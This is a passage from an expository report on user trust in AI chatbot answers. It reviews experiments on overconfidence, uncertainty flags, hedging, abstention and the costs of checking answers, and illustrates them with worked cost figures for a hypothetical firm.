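The distrust also spread to other subjects. In a further experiment, the confident errors were only in maths questions or only in trivia questions. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the kind of question with the errors and by 0.5 cents on the other kind.

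At least some of this distrust was reasonable. Participants didn't know that the errors had stopped, and if the errors had continued, smaller bets would have saved them money. The experiment measures what caution cost them once the errors had stopped. It also lasted less than seven minutes on average, and the researchers think that longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions.

### When feedback helps

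People cope better with a system whose overconfidence never changes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 participants a cloud of coloured dots and an AI system's verdict on which colour was most common, with its confidence. The colours were always equal in number, so participants could only judge the verdict by learning what the confidence levels meant. They got feedback after each of 50 rounds. The group with an overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Their judgements went from 55% correct to 87%, about the same as in the group whose system didn't overstate its confidence.

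When higher confidence meant that the system was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People can learn to discount an overconfident system more easily than to treat high confidence as a sign of error.

The dots experiment is the best evidence that experience can undo the harm from overconfidence, and it qualifies the result from the betting game. What participants learned in round 10 was still true in round 50, whereas the meaning of high confidence changed twice in the betting game. But half of the answers in the dots experiment were wrong, so each person had about 25 errors to learn from, compared with the two or three that a system with a 5% error rate would have produced.

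People who notice that an AI system's confidence is miscalibrated don't always adjust their trust in the right direction. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had help calibrating their trust recognised when a system was overconfident or underconfident. They trusted its predictions less in both cases, even though an underconfident system is right more often than its stated confidence suggests.

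Feedback on a fairly good system can also raise trust without improving people's predictions much. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at speed dating would want a second date. Participants then saw the prediction of an AI model that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Those who learned the outcome each time gave the model's advice more weight overall. Their predictions improved only modestly, and in one of the two experiments the improvement could have been due to chance.

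Part of the explanation is that feedback provoked extreme reactions. The share of revisions that went past the model's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Although a single miss doesn't show that a forecast was bad, people who followed the model and found it further off than their first guess gave it less weight on the next couple and tended to make larger errors.

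At other times people don't seem to react at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change.

That sounds like stubbornness, but the benchmark for rational learning shows why it may not be. Suppose someone starts with an estimate p₀ and gives it as much weight as S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the estimate should be:

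- (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

If p₀ is 80% and S is 10, one right answer raises the estimate to 82% and one wrong answer lowers it to 73%. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider by two points, and Biswas and colleagues can't separate this kind of rounding from a failure to learn. But they found that people changed their estimates more often when the outcome was more surprising, and that the changes people made were close to the benchmark on average.

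Evidence from longer use is thinner. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that users came to see AI tools as more reliable. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and others in which logistics professionals grew to trust an AI system that they knew was imperfect. These users may have learned where the tools worked well. But their trust would also grow if they rarely found out about the tools' mistakes, and trust ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

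### Too much trust and too little

The results of the experiments with conversations and bets are compatible, though they seem to conflict. People who get immediate feedback can remain distrustful after the errors have stopped, while people who get no feedback keep their misplaced trust. Which problem a firm has depends largely on how soon its employees discover mistakes.

Suppose employees at the hypothetical firm notice a burst of errors and then take a quarter of their questions to the $42 consultant, even though the system has returned to its usual 5% error rate. If they act on the other answers unchecked, the average cost per question rises from $20 to $25.50. If instead the error rate rises to 15% and nobody finds out, the firm loses an average of $60 per answer, $18 more than it would pay to ask the consultant every time. These figures are assumed, but in both cases the extra cost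 continues until somebody learns that the error rate has changed.

Distrust may be harder to correct at work than in the laboratory. In the betting game, participants saw whether the system was right no matter how little they bet. An employee who goes straight to the consultant may never see what the system would have answered, and so get no evidence that it has become accurate again. Misplaced trust is also hard to correct when the consequences are slow or ambiguous. If someone follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job, the advice may not be the reason.

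### How many answers it takes

When errors are rare, people learn slowly even from perfect feedback. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone who asks one question a day has a 21% chance of getting only right answers for 30 days. A month of right answers therefore can't show that a system is safe to use unchecked.

Suppose the hypothetical firm's check cost $10 instead of $5. Its checking threshold would be 3.1%, so it should check every answer if the error rate is 5% and none if it is 2%. To tell these apart, the firm could grade a sample of answers and test whether the error rate is above 2%. It might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true rate is 2%, and want an 80% chance of detecting the problem if the true rate is 5%. The standard approximation for the number of answers it needs is:

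- n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 190

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.842 to the 80% chance, and 0.03 is the difference between the two rates. An exact calculation requires somewhat more answers, because errors come in whole numbers. If the firm instead assumed the rate was 5% and wanted to show that it was really 2%, it would need about 250 answers.

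With 1,000 answers a year, the firm would have 190 graded answers in ten weeks if it learned the outcome of every one. If it learned only one outcome in ten, it would need almost two years. An employee who asked 100 questions a year and relied on personal experience would also need almost two years, even if they learned every outcome. Learning the error rate separately for 20 kinds of question would take about 3,800 graded answers. All of these numbers would be higher if errors tended to occur together.

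By the time the firm has its answer, it may be using a different model. Jones and colleagues had to switch to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, which they had used in their early experiments.

### Losses that most people never see

Rare, large losses are the hardest to learn about. Psychologists study this with "decisions from experience", in which people choose repeatedly and learn the odds only from the results. One of the most robust findings, according to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), is that people act as if rare events were less likely than they are (Barron and Erev, 2003; Hertwig et al., 2004). People are thought to do the opposite when they make a single choice from a written description of the odds.

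Small samples alone would produce some of this effect. Suppose ten employees share the hypothetical firm's 1,000 answers equally, and one answer in 2,000 leads to a loss of $35,050, as in the earlier example of rare losses. In any year, about 95% of the employees won't cause such a loss. Judging by their own cheap errors, they would reasonably conclude that the $5 check wastes money, although it saves the firm money overall.

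People who rely on recent memory can also overlook frequent errors. At a 5% error rate, there is a 60% chance that the last ten answers an employee received were all correct. An employee who decided whether to check based on those ten would usually skip the check.

Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found that after a rare event, people first behave as if it had become less likely, most strongly about three choices later. Their sensitivity to it then rises, peaks 12 to 15 choices after the event, and fades again. The timing may be different for someone who uses a chatbot a few times a week. But if employees reacted this way to an expensive mistake, they would be least careful soon after it, and their caution would rise and fall while the risk stayed the same.

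This is consistent with the lasting distrust in the betting game, where participants saw five errors in the first fifteen answers and had no reason to treat errors as rare. Users may therefore stop trusting a system that makes several minor mistakes in a row but keep trusting one that makes a disastrous mistake every few thousand answers.

By sharing their records, colleagues can learn about some of the errors they haven't seen themselves. The ten employees together would encounter a $35,050 loss about once every two years, while one employee asking 100 questions a year would encounter one every 20 years on average.

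## Does flagging uncertainty reduce the losses?

If a system flagged the answers most likely to be wrong, users could avoid a large loss even if they had never seen one. A flag is a mark or phrase telling the user that an answer may be wrong, such as a low confidence score or "I'm not sure, but". Confident wrong answers have no flag, so flagging them should reduce losses if most flags fall on wrong answers and users check the flagged answers.

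### What a flag has to achieve

A flag's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it marks, and its false-flag rate is the share of right answers it marks. Suppose employees at the hypothetical firm check every flagged answer and act on the rest. With sensitivity s and false-flag rate f, the expected cost per answer is:

- c × [ps + (1 − p)f] + pL × (1 − sd)

With flagging, the expected cost is the cost of checking flagged answers plus the expected loss from wrong answers that have no flag or that pass the check.

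The firm still gets 1,000 answers a year, of which 50 are wrong and cost $400 each, and its $5 check catches 80% of errors. Suppose the flag marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and employees check only flagged answers. They check 125 answers for $625. The firm loses $2,400 on the six flagged errors that the check misses and $8,000 on the 20 unflagged errors. The total is $11,025, compared with $9,000 if employees check everything. Unflagged answers are still wrong 2.3% of the time, which is above the firm's 1.56% threshold for checking, so the firm would save money by having employees check those too.

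| Hypothetical firm, 10% false-flag rate | Answers checked | Error rate of unchecked answers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 5% | $20,000 |
| Check flagged answers, 30% sensitivity | 110 | 3.9% | $15,750 |
| Check flagged answers, 60% sensitivity | 125 | 2.3% | $11,025 |
| Check flagged answers, 80% sensitivity | 135 | 1.2% | $7,875 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | – | $9,000 |

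With 10% false flags, the flag needs a sensitivity of about 73% to beat checking every answer. A firm that checks nothing would gain from any flag in the table.

The flag's value also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the error rate were 2% instead of 5%, checking every answer would cost $6,600 a year, and using the flag with 60% sensitivity would reduce that to $4,710. Fewer errors would go unflagged, so the firm could safely leave the unflagged answers unchecked.

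### How well can a system pick out its own errors?

Language models' internal probabilities contain more information about which answers are wrong than their explanations give readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher internal confidence 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

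These percentages give a rough sensitivity for the firm's flag if we assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At a 10% false-flag rate, a score that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would catch about 37% of wrong answers, and the readers' own impressions would catch about 17%. To reach the break-even sensitivity of 73%, the score would have to rank about 91% of pairs correctly.

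The firm could get more from the weaker 75% score by flagging far more answers. Its cheapest policy with that score would be to flag about 79% of all answers, which would catch 96% of the errors and cost about $8,600 a year, $400 less than checking everything. Because checks cost so much less than errors, the flag would mainly be useful for finding the 200 or so answers that are safe to leave unchecked.

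Flagging answers by their stated confidence may do even worse. In Sánchez's test, flagging every answer with a stated confidence below 80 would have missed 72% of the errors, or about half of them under his broader rescoring.

Training can help models express uncertainty when they are wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state its confidence after each answer. The share of wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%, while accuracy hardly changed. They trained another version to write an uncertainty marker partway through its reasoning, and added a small program that used the model's internal state to select which markers to act on. On the questions used for development, this combination caught 88% of 653 wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Across six sets of questions, the marker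 alone appeared on 59% of wrong answers, up from 38%.

Of the answers that the combination flagged, 83% were wrong. The hypothetical firm could not expect that precision, because its system makes far fewer errors. The tested model got only about 29% of the questions right on average, so even random flags would have been correct about 71% of the time. If the development questions were equally hard, the reported figures imply that the combination flagged about 45% of correct answers. At that rate and with 88% sensitivity, only about 9% of the firm's flags would mark a wrong answer. The yearly cost would be about $8,200, still a little below the cost of checking everything. This assumes that the rarer errors of a better system are as easy to spot, which they may not be.

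The reward Guo and colleagues used in training also wouldn't suit the firm. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. A model that maximizes this reward should use the marker only when its chance of being wrong is above 43%, but the firm wants one whenever that chance is above 1.56%. Missing an error costs the firm 63 times as much as an unnecessary check, but the reward penalizes it only a third more than an unnecessary marker.

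### When flags replace checks

The comparisons so far involve users who check everything or nothing. Many people check some answers, and a flag may change which ones.

Suppose employees at the hypothetical firm check half of all answers, chosen at random. They spend $2,500 on checks and act on 30 wrong answers, for a total of $14,500 a year. The firm then introduces a flag with 30% sensitivity and a 10% false-flag rate, and employees start checking only the flagged answers. They now make 110 checks instead of 500, which saves $1,950. But they act on 38 wrong answers instead of 30, which costs another $3,200, so the annual total rises to $15,750.

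The flag is better than random, since 14% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. The firm loses money because employees treat the absence of a flag as a reason not to check. If they had checked every flagged answer and still checked half of the others, the cost would have fallen to $12,375.

Interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* suggest how this displacement could happen. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Others took a confidence percentage to be the share of the response that was accurate or that came from its source, and several switched between meanings during their interviews. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" has less reason to check the answer than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

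### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the best early test of uncertainty flags in ordinary language. The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick search. Most participants also saw an AI system's answers, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants could follow the links in the answers or search the web themselves.

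One group saw answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but". The last group had no AI system. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI system | Final answers that were right |
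|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI system | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy by nine points. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without the AI system did best, which is unsurprising because half of the system's answers were wrong.

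Participants who saw hedges on some answers did not accept more unhedged errors than those who saw only plain answers, which suggests that they did not treat unhedged answers as safe. On questions that the system got wrong, people who saw only plain answers still reached the right answer 33% of the time. In the group with first-person hedges, the figure was 52% when the wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it wasn't. With impersonal hedges, it was 48% and 33%. The first-person hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful even about answers without them. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models in an exploratory analysis. The hedges were also so frequent that they may have made the whole system seem doubtful.

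Participants in the first-person group also reported using their own web search more often for hedged answers (34%) than for the others (23%). Overall, this group reported searching for 27% of answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain answers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

People respond much more strongly to expressed uncertainty when checking takes no effort, as in the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues. Participants there relied on the system only 4% of the time when its reply began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In the medical experiment, participants saw full answers with links and agreed with 73% of those hedged in the first person, though some would have reached the same answer on their own. Small differences in wording can also matter. Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly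 sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%.

### From half wrong to 5% wrong

Any general increase in caution helps when half of the answers are wrong. At the hypothetical firm, only one answer in 20 is wrong, so the same increase could lose money.

Suppose an employee who doesn't accept an answer takes the question to the $42 consultant. Rejecting a right answer then wastes $42, and rejecting a wrong one saves $358. If employees rejected one more of every hundred right answers, the firm would lose $399 a year. To offset that loss, they would have to reject 2.2 more of every hundred wrong answers.

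In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the system was right, participants' final answers were correct on 95% of questions without a hedge and 83% with an impersonal one. First-person hedges lowered the figure from 92% to 89%. If employees reacted the same way to hedges on a random half of the firm's answers, impersonal hedges would cost the firm about $970 a year and first-person hedges would save it about $150. These estimates are too uncertain to show that either wording would save or lose money in practice. But the hedges that raised accuracy in the experiment would be worth very little to the firm unless they appeared mostly on wrong answers.

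### Marks on words and reasoning steps

A single answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts are doubtful. Its 192 participants had a degree and some experience of chatbots but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which answered half of them correctly. One group saw plain answers. Another saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw answers with red shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search the web.

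The shaded words made people agree with the system more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for plain answers. The other two displays made no significant difference to agreement. Shading a few words may have increased agreement by making the rest look more trustworthy. The shading may also have marked the wrong thing, because a model can assign a low probability to a word when there is another way of saying the same thing.

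With the diagram, people did less checking outside the system. They clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for plain answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarized all the key information. The diagram seems to have replaced some outside checking, though many of the skipped searches may only have confirmed a right answer. With the diagram, participants searched for 34% of the questions that the system had got wrong and only 16% of those it had got right. People who saw plain answers also searched for 34% overall, without a significant difference between right and wrong answers. The same comparison isn't possible for link clicks, because the separate rates for right and wrong answers don't match the overall rate.

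None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% with plain answers, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single score. The differences were not significant. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty scores were too low when it was wrong, and that the questions were hard even for people who checked. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Skipping checks does little harm when they catch so few errors, but it would do more at the hypothetical firm, where checks catch 80%. If employees there checked 32% of answers instead of 56%, without choosing better which ones to check, the firm would lose about $2,600 more a year.

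But higher agreement could save the firm money. With shaded words, participants accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. These changes cancel out when half of the answers are wrong. At a 5% error rate, they would save the firm about $1,350 a year by avoiding unnecessary trips to the consultant. The figures in the paper's table differ slightly from those in its text and would reduce the saving to about $450. If each error cost the firm several thousand dollars, the shading would lose it money.

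### Trust, agreement, accuracy and loss

Flagging uncertainty can make people trust a system less without changing what they do, and even if they act differently, their losses may not fall. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. A flag mainly affects the first, so someone who doubts the system but knows nothing about the subject may still follow its answer.

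A warning does little to help someone who can't check the answer and has no fallback. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people each judged 40 answers from a model. Some saw ordinary explanations, while others saw explanations that began with phrases ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at judging which answers were right. But on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had no expert to ask, and most knew too little to do better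 than the model.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If a system adds a paragraph explaining its doubts, the extra length may partly offset the warning.

The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?*, measured only perceptions. In June 2025, each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine, and none of them had to use the answer for anything. Some screenshots included a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or a combination of these. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The low-confidence marks included "30%", so people may have overlooked them or given them little weight. Once participants learned whether the answer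 was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on their trust.

| Study | Share of AI answers that were right | Effect on trust or belief | Effect on agreement | Effect on accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system | Fell with first-person hedges | Rose with first-person hedges |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 50% to 63% | People judged better which answers were right | Not reported separately | None |
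| Villavicencio and colleagues | 50% | None on trust in the system | Rose with shaded words | None |
| *When Should I Trust This?* | About half | Small, and gone once people knew the truth | Not measured | Not measured |

None of the four studies measured financial loss, and participants didn't lose anything by accepting a wrong answer. The three that recorded decisions counted every error equally, so a flag that prevented ten $50 mistakes but missed one that cost $35,050 would score very well, even though it prevented only $500 of $35,550 in losses.

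### Flag or abstain?

A system can also withhold low-confidence answers instead of flagging them. This protects people who would have ignored a flag, but some of the withheld answers would have been right.

Suppose the hypothetical firm's system withheld the answers it would otherwise have flagged, and employees took those questions to the consultant for $42 each.

| Yearly cost (hypothetical firm, 10% false-flag rate) | 60% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity |
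|---|---|---|
| Flag, and employees check every flagged answer | $11,025 | $7,875 |
| Flag, and employees check half of the flagged answers | $15,513 | $13,938 |
| Abstain, and employees ask the consultant | $13,250 | $9,670 |

Flags are cheaper than abstention if employees check every flagged answer. With either sensitivity, an abstaining system withholds 95 right answers a year. Getting them from the consultant instead costs $3,990, while checking them would have cost $475. Abstention is cheaper for wrong answers, because asking the consultant costs $42, while a flagged error costs $85 on average because the check misses one in five. But the system withholds too few wrong answers for this saving to make up the difference.

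Flagging remains cheaper than abstention only if employees check most of the flagged answers. They have to check at least about 75% of them when sensitivity is 60%, and at least 85% when it is 80%.

Abstention is also better when most of the doubtful answers are wrong. For the firm, the consultant becomes cheaper than a check once the chance of error passes 46%. Guo and colleagues trained a system whose flagged answers were wrong 83% of the time, so a user with the firm's costs and equally hard questions should prefer not to see them. Their method can also use the marker to make the system look up evidence before it answers. The user then doesn't have to notice a flag or act on it, though the new answer can still be wrong.

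Flags also let different users make different choices about the same answer. If a student and a surgeon both see that an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, only the surgeon might need to check it. A system that abstains has to use one cut-off for both, unless it knows what each would lose from a wrong answer.

### False alarms and blanket warnings

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. It could make flags less effective over months of use, but the flagging experiments can't show whether it does, because each participant saw at most 40 answers in one session.

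False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. With 60% sensitivity and a 10% false-flag rate, 95 of the hypothetical firm's 125 flags are on correct answers. Employees' checks of flagged answers also miss some real errors, so only about one check in five finds a mistake. If the firm switched to a system that was wrong 1% of the time, with the same sensitivity and false-flag rate, only 6% of flags would mark a wrong answer, so flags would seem less useful as the system improved.

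Most of these false alarms are still worth checking. When 24% of flagged answers are wrong, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $77. Even at 6%, it prevents about $18. But employees spend their own time on the check immediately and may never see the losses they avoid. If they ignored one flag in ten, the firm's cost with the 80%-sensitive flag would rise from $7,875 to about $9,090, slightly more than the cost of checking everything. However, people who tire of checking 135 answers a year would probably tire much sooner of checking all 1,000.

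A blanket disclaimer, such as a notice that the AI can make mistakes, flags every answer. Its sensitivity and false-flag rate are both 100%, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. The firm would pay $9,000 a year if employees obeyed the disclaimer by checking every answer, and would lose $20,000 if they ignored it. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such warnings are everywhere on the major platforms, but that users often still accept wrong answers without examining them.

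People may also treat more specific hedges as disclaimers if they don't believe the hedges reflect real doubt. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, most said it couldn't find or understand the answer. But a few thought it was avoiding liability, trying to seem more human, or following a rule against giving medical advice. The researchers point out that hedging may not reduce over-reliance among people who think this.

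In principle, if uncertainty flags are selective and well calibrated, people have less reason to tire of them and can learn something from them that they wouldn't learn from a disclaimer. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a calibrated system may still be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

It is difficult to tell wrong answers from right ones well enough. To catch 80% of wrong answers while flagging only 10% of right ones, a confidence score would have to rate the right answer higher in about 93% of pairs containing one of each, again assuming bell curves. For the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, the figure was 75% to 78%. Even at 93%, about 70% of the flags would be false alarms, because only one in twenty of the firm's answers is wrong.

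## When is checking worth its price, and who has reason to pay for it?

At the hypothetical firm, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $16 per answer, so employees should check every answer unless they have a good flag for which ones to skip. Real users may not check when a check is worth its price. For many, checking seems to be a habit, and the person who would pay for a check often isn't the one who would bear the loss.

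### How often people check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions, 63 opened none, and only 54 checked some answers but not others.

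People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open a web page. (The researchers measured trust only after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.)

If the hypothetical firm's employees behaved like this, most of the avoidable cost would come from the people who never check. An employee who handles 100 answers a year costs the firm $900 if they check every answer and $2,000 if they check none. The firm would save more by getting the non-checkers to start checking than by urging everyone to be a little more careful.

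Checks save money only if they catch errors, and in this experiment they seem to have caught few. People who opened more web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, which passed the test in 2001, but many pages list Asian elephants, which passed in 2006. Participants also had only about 10 pence at stake per question, and most people who opened the survey left rather than install the extension.

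In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users in real conversations replied after a chatbot made a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. Users questioned the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 such replies, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it. Questioning was concentrated in some conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned at least 71% of the answers. Expressions of uncertainty in the chatbot's answer were only slightly associated with requests for support.

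The 28.7% can't be read as the share of answers that people check, because the records don't contain searches made outside the chat. It also includes people who disputed an answer they already knew was wrong, and people who only asked the same chatbot whether it was sure, which is a weak check because the chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes. A language model sorted the replies, though a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels it gave to requests for support and disputes.

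Checking may take effort partly because chatbots rarely link to their evidence. In the same records, about 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Even if a third of those appeals were counted by mistake, as a small audit suggests, a user who wanted to see the evidence would usually have had to find it without a link.

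### Asking a second AI system

A second AI system can answer the same question for a few cents. If its answer differs from the first, at least one of them is wrong. If both systems give the same wrong answer, the check misses the error, so its detection rate is:

- d = 1 − w × m

Here w is the chance that the second system is also wrong when the first one is, and m is the chance that their wrong answers match.

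Suppose the hypothetical firm pays 10 cents per answer for a second AI system's opinion and takes every disagreement to the $42 consultant. Each system is wrong 5% of the time.

| Hypothetical firm | w | m | Errors caught | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, four answer options | 5% | 33% | 98% | $4.49 |
| Some overlap | 50% | 60% | 70% | $8.62 |
| Heavy overlap | 90% | 90% | 19% | $16.91 |
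| Identical errors | 100% | 100% | 0% | $20.10 |

The 60% comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues' comparison of 71 models, and the other percentages are assumptions. With some overlap in errors, the second system is still cheaper than the $5 employee check, which costs $10.68 an answer when employees refer the mistakes they catch to the consultant. But the firm could trust agreement between the systems too much. If their errors were independent, about one in 1,100 of the answers on which they agreed would be wrong, compared with one in 63 with some overlap.

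Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted other AI tools more often answered more questions correctly, and they recommend doing so. But their results don't show that the other tools exposed errors. Visiting AI tools was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot had been right, but there was no clear effect when it had been wrong. Participants were also no more accurate on questions for which they visited more AI tools than usual. Another tool may have reassured people who would otherwise have rejected a right answer, which is useful but doesn't reduce over-reliance. People who use several tools may also be better at this kind of question anyway. The questions were a hard test for a second AI system, because chatbots and AI search summaries in general tend to get them wrong.

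### When a check can't change the decision

Decision theorists measure what a check is worth by its expected value of information:

- value of information = expected cost of the best choice without the check − expected cost of choosing after seeing its result

Neither cost includes the price of the check. The firm's check is worth the $16 of loss it prevents on average.

A check that can't change what someone does has no value, however accurate it is. Suppose one of the firm's answers has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the check can find a mistake but can't supply the right answer. If the check finds a mistake, the employee goes to the consultant. If it finds none, the answer still has a 23% chance of being wrong, because the check misses one error in five. Acting on that answer would cost $92 on average, which is more than going to the consultant would cost. The employee should therefore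 go to the consultant either way, and the firm shouldn't pay anything for the check.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models recognise such cases. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row. The instructions gave all the probabilities and prices, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. In 74 scenarios, the model first decided whether to pay to test one of two partners, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Buying a test was the best choice in 42 of these and a waste of money in the other 32.

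In one of the 32 cases, an archive team could test a junior source at a cost of 0.30. The result would have lowered the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046, so the test wasn't worth running. The expected total cost was 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it, an increase of 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models chose to run it.

Most of the models bought too many tests. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it should have bought none, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In total, the seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if free. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 5.

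Models also missed information they could have got without a test. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. But reserving both showed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost 14 times, even though it bought explicit tests far too readily. An employee who blends the AI system's answer with the consultant's advice has the same problem, since a bad result won't show which of them was wrong.

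These results are about language models, not people, and they matter most where AI agents decide for themselves when to check one another's work. The scenarios also stated every price and probability, an advantage few real users have. On a separate set of 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the calculated probability that each partner was reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight earlier mistakes but made five new ones.

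### Choosing among checks of different prices

A firm may have several ways to check an answer, such as a cheap AI verifier, a better one or an expert. No single method is likely to be best for every kind of question. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) proposes an algorithm that learns which method to use as the answers come in.

For each answer, the algorithm randomly picks a verifier from a pool of cheap ones, favouring those that have done well. The verifier scores how likely the answer is to be right. The algorithm combines this score with a measure of how often the original system gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold and rejects it if below a lower one. For scores in between, it consults an "oracle", an expensive source that is assumed to be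 always right.

When the oracle reveals the truth, the algorithm adjusts that verifier's thresholds to keep two kinds of error near chosen targets: accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. It also updates its preference among the verifiers, using this loss:

- loss = λ × (combined score − truth)² + (1 − λ) × price

Truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, prices run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to price. With λ at 0.5, a verifier with a price of 0.1 that scores a wrong answer 0.9 has a loss of 0.455. A verifier with a price of 0.4 that scores the same answer 0.3 has a loss of 0.245, so the more expensive verifier did better on this answer.

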